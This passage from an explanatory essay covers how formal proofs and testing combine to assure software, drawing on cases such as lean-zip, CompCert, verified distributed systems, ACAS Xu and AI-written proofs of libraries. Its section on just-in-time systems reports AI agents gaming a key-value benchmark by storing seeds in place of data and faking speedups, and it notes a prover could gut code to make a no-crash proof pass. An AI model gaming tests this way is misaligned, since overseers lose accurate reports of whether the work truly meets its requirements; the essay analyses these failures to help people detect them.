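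With PerMIT, the user approves individual values for a particular tool rather than whole transactions, so the agent can take a bad action even if the user checks each value carefully. Suppose the user approves two account numbers and two amounts for the same payment tool, intending 30 for Anna and 60 for Ahmed. The agent can later pay 60 to Anna without asking again, because the user has approved both her account number and that amount. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that approving whole transactions would require extending the model.

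Stricter rules allow fewer bad choices, but they also block useful work. In one of LeanGuard's tests, agents had permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

How well a barrier works therefore depends on the harm. The proved gate is a weak barrier against an unjustified refund of 30, because it approves the refund whenever the day's total is 70 or less. Against that harm, the shop still relies mainly on the model's measured failure rate.

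## Where do failures appear when only part of a system is verified?

If the shop proves only its gate and ledger correct, a failure can still start in the parser, the payment client or the learned model. It can also start in the compiler or runtime the proofs rely on, in the code that passes data between proved and unproved parts, in how correct parts interact, or in a requirement nobody wrote down. Researchers have documented all these kinds of failure, mostly in research prototypes.

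### An unproved module and a faulty runtime

Lean-zip is a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

for all data smaller than one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the library in April 2026. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on the code that compresses data and the code that opens several kinds of compressed file. It also wrote 48 files that imitate known attacks on similar software. In 105,823,818 runs, tools that watch for memory errors found none in lean-zip's own code. But the fuzzing exposed two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

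One failure was in the module that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and the module requested that many bytes without checking the figure against the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive with a listed file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this to take a service offline (a denial of service). The module is part of the same library and is also written in Lean, but it has no theorems.

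The other bug was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. This sum can wrap around, as it did in the gate with 32-bit numbers. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may then write far past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug.

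The clean result for lean-zip's own code is good evidence of memory safety, but it is weaker evidence for the proofs. The agent had no information about the theorems and attributed the lack of memory faults to Lean's type system, which also protects Lean programs without proofs. The tools checked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output, so they hardly tested the theorem above. That theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's compressor produced, whereas an attacker can send any file.

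### Boundaries between proved and unproved code

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer in advance. The comparison is valid only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour.

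Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In CompCert, six of the mistranslations came from the front end, an unproved stage that prepares the source code for the proved ones. One involved `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which should equal 1 because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1, but CompCert produced 0. A compiler gets this wrong answer if it treats −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into 4,294,967,295.

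Two more bugs appeared at the other end, where CompCert passes its output to an assembler, the program that produces the final machine code. CompCert put −44,432 into an instruction that can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Its formal description of the processor left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler to reject out-of-range numbers, which it did.

Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in the proved optimisation stages between these two ends, although they found some in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence that these stages translate programs correctly, because they spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and designed Csmith to target exactly these stages. The evidence doesn't extend to floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, which Csmith could not generate.

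Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several servers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets and makes disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

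| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

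The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules that the servers follow to stay consistent, even though they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for such bugs. Programmers often make mistakes in these protocols, which were the part that the proofs covered.

Most of the bugs in the shim layer came from a wrong assumption about the network, the disk or available memory. Verdi's server relied on a single network read to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when a read returned only part of one. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can duplicate packets, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

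One bug complicates the claim that the proved parts had no bugs. The leading Verdi server crashed if another server had missed more than 500,000 requests and asked to catch up. A function from the proved code called itself once for each missing entry until it ran out of stack memory. The function would have returned the correct result on a machine with enough memory, but the proof did not take memory limits into account.

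The bug in IronFleet's build tool had the widest effect. The tool read only the verifier's first message and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. When this happened, the tool accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. The prover in IronFleet's own download crashed at startup because of incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues recommend checking for such failures by confirming that the verification tools reject a program with a false assertion.

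### Correct parts in an unsafe whole

Two correct parts can also fail together if they define the same term differently. Suppose the shop's ledger returns the total refunds the bank has *paid*, but the gate needs the total it has *approved* itself. The bank has paid 60, and the gate approves another 30. Before the bank confirms that payment, the model proposes a refund of 40. The ledger still returns 60, so the gate approves this request too, and the approved total reaches 130 even though both parts meet their own specifications.

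A well-known case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original lookup table took up over 2 gigabytes, so researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. A network takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and outputs either a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

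*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving properties of such networks and tested it on ten properties. One was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the method proved this for all 42 networks checked. Across all 171 combinations of a network and a property, the method proved the property in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Of the 36 violations, 35 concerned a single property, and the researchers later judged those 35 acceptable.

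Each of these proofs covers one answer from one network. In flight, the system gives new advice every second. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft and so the next input, and the previous advice helps determine which network runs next. A closed-loop analysis includes this feedback. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports one that favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed.

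They worked backwards from the near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. To make the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this step until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. In the second case, they had found an encounter that began at a safe distance and ended in a near-collision.

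The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, confirmed the results. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back. A network could give this advice and still satisfy the property about aircraft straight ahead, because the other aircraft came from behind.

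Ordinary simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number researchers had used to evaluate the prototype. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When their altitudes converged during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches should contain none. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a near-collision, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

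These results do not show how often the prototype would have failed in real traffic, or that flying without it would have been safer. They also do not apply to later collision-avoidance systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still uses related networks as a test case but describes them as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

Closed-loop analysis can also prove that a system is safe. Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs was safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the problem in two for systems that advise pilots to climb or descend. Earlier work had proved that an aircraft stays safe as long as the advice stays within certain limits, so it is enough to prove that the network's advice stays within them. The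 result then holds for flights of any length.

### A requirement that nobody wrote down

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a key-value store became six times faster without storing its data. AI agents wrote the store, then tested and revised it over many rounds. After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput suddenly jumped. A reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values.

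The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a client asked for it. The tests compared the returned bytes with the ones written and found no difference. In an example specification from Liu and colleagues, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 gigabytes. The seeds would take up only 4 gigabytes, which fits within the 8 gigabytes of memory allowed.

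That example specification does require a read to return the last value written, and the program met this requirement for every value in the benchmark. It did not meet the broader requirement

read(*k*) = *v* after write(*k*, *v*), for every key *k* and every value *v*.

No program can meet that requirement by keeping only 16 bytes per key, because there are far more possible 100-byte values than 16-byte seeds. An attempt to prove that the program met it would therefore have failed and exposed the trick. But the proof would have succeeded if someone had copied the benchmark's assumption into the theorem, restricting *v* to values that the benchmark generates. This is why, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, a machine-checked proof would not by itself have closed the requirement gap or the model gap.

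Lean-zip was optimised in a similar way under the stronger kind of requirement. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that AI agents repeatedly changed the library to make it faster, and each change had to keep the proof valid. In one benchmark, it compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program, although other libraries were faster. Because the theorem covers arbitrary data, the agents could not gain speed by exploiting a pattern in the test files in a way that would lose other people's data.

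The key-value store had only tests, but the specification of a proved system can also omit a requirement. IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests, so a request that arrives twice takes effect once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they knew the specification left this out and did not consider it part of the proved guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The theorem about our gate has the same limitation. If a request for 30 arrives twice, the gate can approve both, and the customer gets 60 while the total stays below 100.

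Adding a requirement after each failure helps, but it takes many rounds. Liu and colleagues made the benchmark's values unpredictable and had another AI agent regularly read the code for tricks and write new tests. Of the nine tricks and faults they describe, the agent missed two when reading the code, and only the correctness tests or a human reviewer caught them. One was a store that kept a single bit per key and no values, which made it appear 37 times faster. The other caused 3 of 675 million reads to return a damaged value and went unnoticed in ten code reviews.

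### How much the absence of faults in proved code shows

None of these searches found a result that contradicted a theorem. Fonseca and colleagues explain that such failures should be rare because a proved part can violate its specification only if the program contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

The compiler tests support this explanation best, because Yang and colleagues used the same tool, Csmith, on compilers with and without proofs. During the study, after they reported the bugs in the front end, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of that stage. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations.

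The evidence from distributed systems is weaker. Fonseca and colleagues collected 555 known bugs from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of them were in the protocols. That is about 2%, so finding none among the verified systems' 16 bugs could easily be chance. A fairer comparison leaves out features that the research systems mostly lacked, such as management tools. Among bugs in communication, recovery, logging and protocols, the protocols' share was 12 of 58, or about a fifth. If the same share applied to the verified systems, 11 bugs would include none in the protocols about 8% of the time. This rough calculation ignores that the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs, which makes finding none more impressive.

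A proof prevents few bugs when most of them are outside the part it covers. By the same figures, even a perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented at most 12 of the 555 bugs, while 390 were in storage and management tools. But a count of bugs doesn't measure how much harm each one did, and a protocol bug can corrupt every copy of the data.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objects that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods. Jones says the useful question is which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither study shows which method does. Fonseca and colleagues themselves warn against comparing bug counts, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. These studies therefore support the claim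 that proofs prevent faults in the code they cover, but not that proofs are the best use of a limited budget.

### Does a "verified" label misdirect attention?

People who hear that a system is "verified" may stop checking the parts that have no proof. The lean-zip experimenter worried that an AI agent might likewise give up early if it believed the code had no bugs, and so removed all theorems and documentation before starting it. But kirancodes.me reports no second run with the theorems left in, so the experiment doesn't show whether the "verified" label would have made a difference.

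The location of the bugs doesn't show that verification draws attention away from unproved code, either. If proofs remove faults from the code they cover, the remaining faults will be elsewhere even if everyone pays equal attention to every part. One sign of misdirected attention would be more bugs in the unproved code of verified projects than in similar code from other projects. Researchers could also give reviewers the same code with and without the "verified" label and compare what they find. None of the studies here made either comparison.

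A few of the cases are consistent with the worry. Verdi's developers proved a difficult protocol correct, but their code erased old snapshots too early, a mistake that an ordinary code review might have caught. Verdi was a research prototype, so they may simply have spent little time on the parts they were not researching. CompCert's developers, by contrast, had considered what the assembler would do and were right.

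A label that states what the proof covers and assumes can also show testers where to look. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in code and specifications that typically came to a few hundred lines per system, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. Their tests for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but that figure probably overstates how well the tests would find new bugs, because the researchers designed them after studying these ones. For the shop, "the approved total stays within 100 if the gate handles one request at a time and the ledger returns the total approved" would be a better label than "verified refund agent", because it gives testers two assumptions to test.

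## How are proofs and tests combined on the same software?

One way to combine proofs and tests is to test the assumptions behind a proof. Engineers also prove properties of a small model and test the real code against it, prove some units of a program correct and test the rest, or turn existing tests into theorems. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype for teams whose code is written by AI agents. The prototype uses proofs where possible and tests elsewhere. This division is safe only if the proofs and tests rely on compatible assumptions at the boundary between the proved and tested parts.

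### Proving a model and testing the code against it

Amazon maintains two versions of Cedar, the rule language behind AWS's gate for agents. Customers use a fast version written in Rust. The other is a smaller model written in Lean, and Amazon's engineers have proved several properties of it, including that it refuses any request that a rule forbids. They haven't proved this about the Rust code. Instead, they run both versions on randomly generated rules and requests and investigate every difference.

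Let *m*(*x*) be the model's answer to an input *x*, and *c*(*x*) the production code's answer. The proof shows that *m*(*x*) has the desired property for every *x*. If a test then finds that

*c*(*x*) = *m*(*x*),

the production code's answer has the property too, for that *x*. One comparison therefore checks every theorem about the answer at once, and the engineers don't need a separate test for each. For inputs that nobody has tried, the theorems still cover only the model.

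Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that the proofs exposed 4 bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. Random testing exposed another 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar. These tests included comparisons of the Rust code with the model and property-based tests of code that has no model. The two counts don't show which method is better, because the methods look for different mistakes. The comparisons find places where the Rust code departs from the model, while a proof can expose a mistake that both versions share.

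The formal model can also be written after the code. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line. Each translation had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers about 16% of CPython.

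One of the copied functions calculates how many numbers a range contains. Counting from 0 in steps of 3 and stopping before 10 gives 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4 numbers: 0, 3, 6 and 9. Both the original and the Lean copy use numbers that wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so a proof about the copy has to account for overflow. Our `step` uses natural numbers instead, so we rely on the tests to find overflow.

Comparing a faithful copy with the original can't reveal the original's bugs, because the copy has them too. Trying to prove properties of the copies did reveal such bugs, and led to 418 bug reports. Most of these bugs are small, but Andrews and Zhang estimate that about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

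A model can be useful even if nobody proves anything about it. Engineers can use one as a reference for fuzzing and for checking later changes, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec*. Amazon had already done something similar with ShardStore, more than 40,000 lines of Rust that store data on the disks of the cloud service S3. Its developers change it constantly, so they would have had to keep repairing a complete proof. The team wrote small reference models instead, as Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*. For example, a simple in-memory table stands in for the complicated index on disk. The tests run the same random operations on both and compare the results.

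The comparison has to be looser after a crash, because a store is allowed to lose data that it has not yet reported as safely written. The tests simulate crashes and then check that everything the store had reported as safe is still there.

To find mistakes that depend on timing, the ShardStore team used tools that control the order in which parallel parts of the program run. Suppose two copies of our gate each read the total of 60 and then write a new total after approving a refund of 40. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one copy finishes before the other starts, and the second request fails as it should. In the other four, both copies read 60 before either writes, and the shop approves 80 more. An ordinary test might rarely hit one of these four, since the steps take so little time, but a tool that controls the order can try all six. With 20 steps in each copy,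 there would be about 138 billion orders. Because the number grows so quickly, the team tried every order only in small cases and sampled orders at random in larger ones.

Together, these methods kept 16 bugs out of production, including subtle ones involving crashes and timing. They don't guarantee that ShardStore is free of such bugs, but its developers could maintain the models and tests themselves as the program changed.

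### Joining proved and tested units with contracts

A proof can also cover part of the production code while tests cover the rest. The parts then need contracts. A function's contract consists of a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees if the precondition holds.

Suppose the shop wants to prove its production gate correct for 32-bit unsigned numbers. The proof fails at first because of the overflow that the property-based test found. The shop therefore adds the precondition

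*amount* < 2³¹.

The total is at most 100 and the amount is now at most 2,147,483,647, so their sum is at most 2,147,483,747. That is below 2³², so the sum can't wrap around. The proof succeeds, but it covers only requests that meet the precondition.

The parser creates the requests, so it must meet the precondition. Because the shop hasn't proved the parser correct, it turns the precondition into a property-based test. Whatever text the language model writes, the parser must either reject the proposal or pass on an amount below 2³¹. The test generator should produce amounts just below 2³¹, exactly 2³¹ and far above it.

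The contract also has to fit the number type. If a programmer switched the gate to signed 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, a request for exactly that amount would meet the precondition but still overflow whenever the total was above 0.

The programming language Ada and its subset SPARK, which is designed for proof, let programmers write contracts in the program itself. The prover treats a contract as a formula, and the compiler can turn the same contract into a check that runs during tests. In *Integrating Formal Program Verification with Testing*, Comar, Kanig and Moy (2012) examine when such a mixture is at least as strong as testing everything. The tests have to cover three things:

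- Where tested code calls a proved function, they check the function's precondition at each call.
- Where proved code calls a tested function, they check that function's postcondition.
- Where the prover relies on assumptions that no contract mentions, they check those too.

The parser's requests to the gate need a precondition check. If the shop had only tested its ledger, the gate's calls to the ledger would need a postcondition check. The contract would state that the ledger returns the total *approved*, so a ledger that returned the total *paid* would fail the test.

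Unstated assumptions are easier to overlook. A prover may assume that every variable has a valid value before the program reads it, that a function changes only the data it is declared to change, and that two parameters never refer to the same place in memory. Suppose a proved function adds a refund to the total and then sets the refund to 0 so that nobody counts it twice. If a caller passes the same variable as both the total and the refund, the total ends at 0. SPARK's rules forbid such a call in proved code, but tested code written in another language can still make it. Ada compilers can add run-time checks for some of these mistakes, and those checks then run during the tests.

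Being at least as strong as testing is a modest standard. The tests only sample the parser's behaviour, and if one rare text gets an amount of 2³¹ or more past the parser, the theorem about the gate doesn't apply to that request. The shop could leave the check switched on in production, so that the gate refuses any such amount. Better still, it could rewrite the gate's comparison as

*amount* ≤ 100 − *total*.

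Since the total is between 0 and 100, the subtraction can't wrap around, and the gate is correct for every 32-bit amount. The shop no longer needs the precondition or the test that supported it. It is therefore worth trying to remove an assumption before testing it.

A large project on Rust's standard library shows how much work contracts take. Many of the library's functions are "unsafe", which means the caller must meet some conditions that the compiler doesn't check. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, contributors wrote 725 harnesses by hand in the first year for one verification tool, Kani, 694 of them with contracts. The project then built a tool to generate harnesses automatically. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that this tool produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed Kani's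 checks for certain kinds of undefined behaviour (operations whose result the language leaves open). Across the manual and automatic harnesses, the project verified only 989 functions against contracts. Unlike the general rule against undefined behaviour, which is the same for every function, a contract has to state what a particular function requires and does.

### Turning tests into theorems

Most projects have no contracts, but many have fuzzing harnesses, which run the program on many inputs to check that it doesn't crash. A proof can extend this check to all inputs.

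Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The harnesses came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the steps:

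1. The pipeline compiles a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It includes checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program.

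The theorem states that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion. It holds for every reply from the modelled operating system and every modelled arrangement of memory. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness might compress data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails also shows, without anyone having to write a new specification, that decompression restores the original data, at least for inputs below the size limit.

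The team applied the method to 239 harnesses, and Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It also reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines in total, and to roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

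A prover that is allowed to repair the program could remove the program's functionality to prove that it never crashes. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, rewards Claude for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit. Where Claude did change a library, the theorem covers only the patched version, so people who still run the old version get no guarantee.

The theorems also cover only programs that run in a single thread, include all their libraries in one file and stay within a fixed memory limit. Most phones and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so they run a different compiled program from the one in the proof. If the RISC-V proof rules out a mistake in the source code, that mistake will usually be absent from the other compiled program too, but the proof doesn't cover errors that another compiler or processor introduces.

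### One safe read and one unsafe read

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification, because it usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order. They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of bytes, reads from it and closes it. The library remembers its position in the stream, and a program can read the stream in several portions. Before each read, the library should reduce the requested length to the number of bytes left. Instead, it compares the request with the length of the whole stream:

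```
if (len > cap) len = cap;               // faulty
if (len > cap - pos) len = cap - pos;   // correct
```

Here `len` is the requested length, `cap` the length of the stream and `pos` the current position. Suppose a program opens a stream of 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63, and asks for 40 bytes twice:

| Read | Position before | Bytes left | Bytes copied by the faulty library |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 0–39 |
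| Second | 40 | 24 | 40–79 |

The second read runs 16 bytes past the end of the stream and may reveal or misuse whatever is stored there. The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The faulty line and the correct line behave the same at position 0, so the harness never crashes, and a proof that it never crashes is valid for every input up to 64 MB. Our shop would have the same problem if it proved only that the gate never overflows on the first request of the day.

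Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that generate every legal sequence of calls. If a harness could call functions in any order, it might read from a stream after closing it and crash, and the theorem would be false even for a correct library. The proposed harness interprets the input bytes as a list of commands to open, read or close. It tracks whether a stream is open and skips any command that would break the rules. A proof that this harness never crashes would cover every program that uses the library correctly, and an attempt to prove it for the faulty library would fail at the second read.

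AI agents wrote such harnesses for 29 of the libraries in the Anthropic and Theorem project, and people reviewed them. On average, the new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's public functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. In the data library cJSON, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. These figures include only functions named in the harness, not code that those functions run indirectly. A single call that reads a whole file may run much of a library, so the 22.1% probably understates how much code the original proofs covered. Neither average measures how many call sequences a harness allows.

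The new harnesses need careful review because they are specifications too. The published example for the small library takes the stream's length from a single byte, so it never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes. It also reads at most 63 bytes at a time and has at most one stream open, although Lim and colleagues count a 64-byte read and several open streams among the legal uses. A proof about this harness would cover the second read, but not every legal program. It would miss reads of 64 bytes, the only length the original fuzz harness requests, and any failure on a stream's 256th byte.

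These proofs will also be harder. A fuzz harness starts from a fresh state and makes a few calls, whereas the new harnesses allow any number of calls. As with the gate, the prover needs an invariant that every call preserves. For the small library, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the length of the stream. The faulty line breaks it, since 40 + 40 is more than 64. In real libraries, the invariant has to describe complicated structures in memory, and the proof has to work on the compiled program. Lim and colleagues have not proved their harnesses and have published them as challenges for others. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 public functions, which would have made the harness too large to review properly.

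The objection limits what the 239 theorems mean, but each one still rules out crashes on a route that attackers often use, such as opening a damaged file. Proofs and tests also support each other. Lim and colleagues report that ordinary testing with their new harnesses exposed further bugs, though they don't say how many.

### Proving what Signal's code keeps secret

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of stronger properties for a single target, libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the first key exchange.

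An agent wrote the specifications in Lean with guidance from people. Other agents then wrote the proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The library's code was not changed, so there is no need to ask what a patch changed.

Here too, the proof is about a harness. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the compiled program covers sessions and messages between two people, not the whole of libsignal. The theorems therefore don't cover group chats.

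| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 harnesses in 123 libraries | One harness for Signal's library |
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Secrecy, authentication and recovery after key theft |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz harnesses | An agent guided by people |
| Processor model | RISC-V | AArch64, a design by Arm |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
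| Length of proofs | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports over three million lines of proof. The kernel checks the proofs, so the more important figure is the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is a lot to review, and a mistake there could make a theorem weaker than it appears.

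Security proofs also need assumptions about cryptography, and Chaudhuri and colleagues use two standard kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key. A computational proof covers any attack that uses a limited amount of computing, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve within that limit. If someone found a fast way to solve one of those problems, the computational proof would still be valid, but the messages could be exposed.

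By comparison, the theorems from Anthropic and Theorem need no cryptographic assumptions, since a memory error doesn't depend on whether the cryptography is hard to break. They also don't show that any message stays secret, because a program can send everyone's keys to an attacker without crashing.

### Testing what the proof assumes

All these proofs about compiled programs depend on a model of the processor. If the model is wrong, the theorem may not hold for any real processor. A recent proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system, shows how such mistakes are found.

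*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves the correctness of the compiled xv6 kernel and several programs that run on it. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proofs, written largely by Claude, have about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. That is roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. The work took 102 days. One theorem states that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can only respond with `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers eight processor cores running at once, interrupts at any moment, and power failures.

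The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A system that prints nothing would satisfy it, just as a gate that refuses every request satisfies the limit of 100. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest checking for this by running xv6 under QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware, and typing the command. The words appear, so the theorem isn't true merely because the system does nothing. This test takes a minute and checks something that the 1.6 million lines of proof don't establish.

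For the processor, the team used the formal model maintained by RISC-V International, the organisation behind the design. This model existed independently of the xv6 project, so its developers had not tailored it to make this proof succeed. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, one in the processor model, and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean.

A proof is a demanding test of the processor model it relies on, but it is better at exposing one kind of mistake than another. If the model allows harmful behavior that real processors never show, the proof of a correct kernel gets stuck, and someone has to find out why. If the model leaves out harmful behavior that does occur on real processors, the proof becomes easier and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. CompCert's model of its target processor had this second kind of mistake because it left out the limit on the size of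 numbers in an instruction. Engineers have to compare the model with real hardware to find such omissions.

The xv6 proof makes one such assumption about memory. When a core writes two values, the model assumes that other cores never see the second write without the first. RISC-V permits processors that don't guarantee this. Engineers could test a particular chip with two short programs and two memory locations, *data* and *flag*, which both start at 0:

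| Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|
| Write 1 to *data* | Read *flag* |
| Write 1 to *flag* | Wait until the read is complete, using a "fence" instruction |
| | Read *data* |

If core 2 ever reads 1 from *flag* and then 0 from *data*, the chip violates the assumption, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If this never happens in a billion runs, the test supports the assumption, but the chip might still violate it under conditions the test didn't create. The model also assumes that a power failure never leaves a single disk sector half written. Engineers could test that by repeatedly cutting the power to a real disk during writes.

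Programming languages present a similar problem, because a proof about a program assumes a precise meaning for the language. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The proof can't show that this description is right. To measure how closely it matches CPython, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters, OpenNET reports. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the researchers attributed the other 850 or so to known edge cases.

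Fuzzing a proved program can also test its trusted base, the parts that the proof assumes are correct. For example, fuzzing lean-zip exposed an overflow in Lean's runtime (kirancodes.me). The test should run the program as users receive it, with the real compiler, runtime and operating system, because replacing any of them with a simulation leaves the real one untested.

The assumption about the refund gate that most needs testing is that the gate handles one request at a time. The shop can set the total to 60 in a copy of its live system, send two requests for 40 at the same moment and check that the gate approves only one. The shop should repeat this test many times, and again whenever it changes how it runs the gate.

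## How much confidence does a mixture of proofs and tests justify?

The shop now has proofs about its gate and ledger, property-based tests of its parser and payment client, and a measured failure rate for its language model. Before switching the agent on, the owner needs to know how much confidence this evidence justifies. Engineers can write an assurance case, which links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. For some pairs of barriers, they can also calculate how often both will fail at once.

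### The parts of an assurance case

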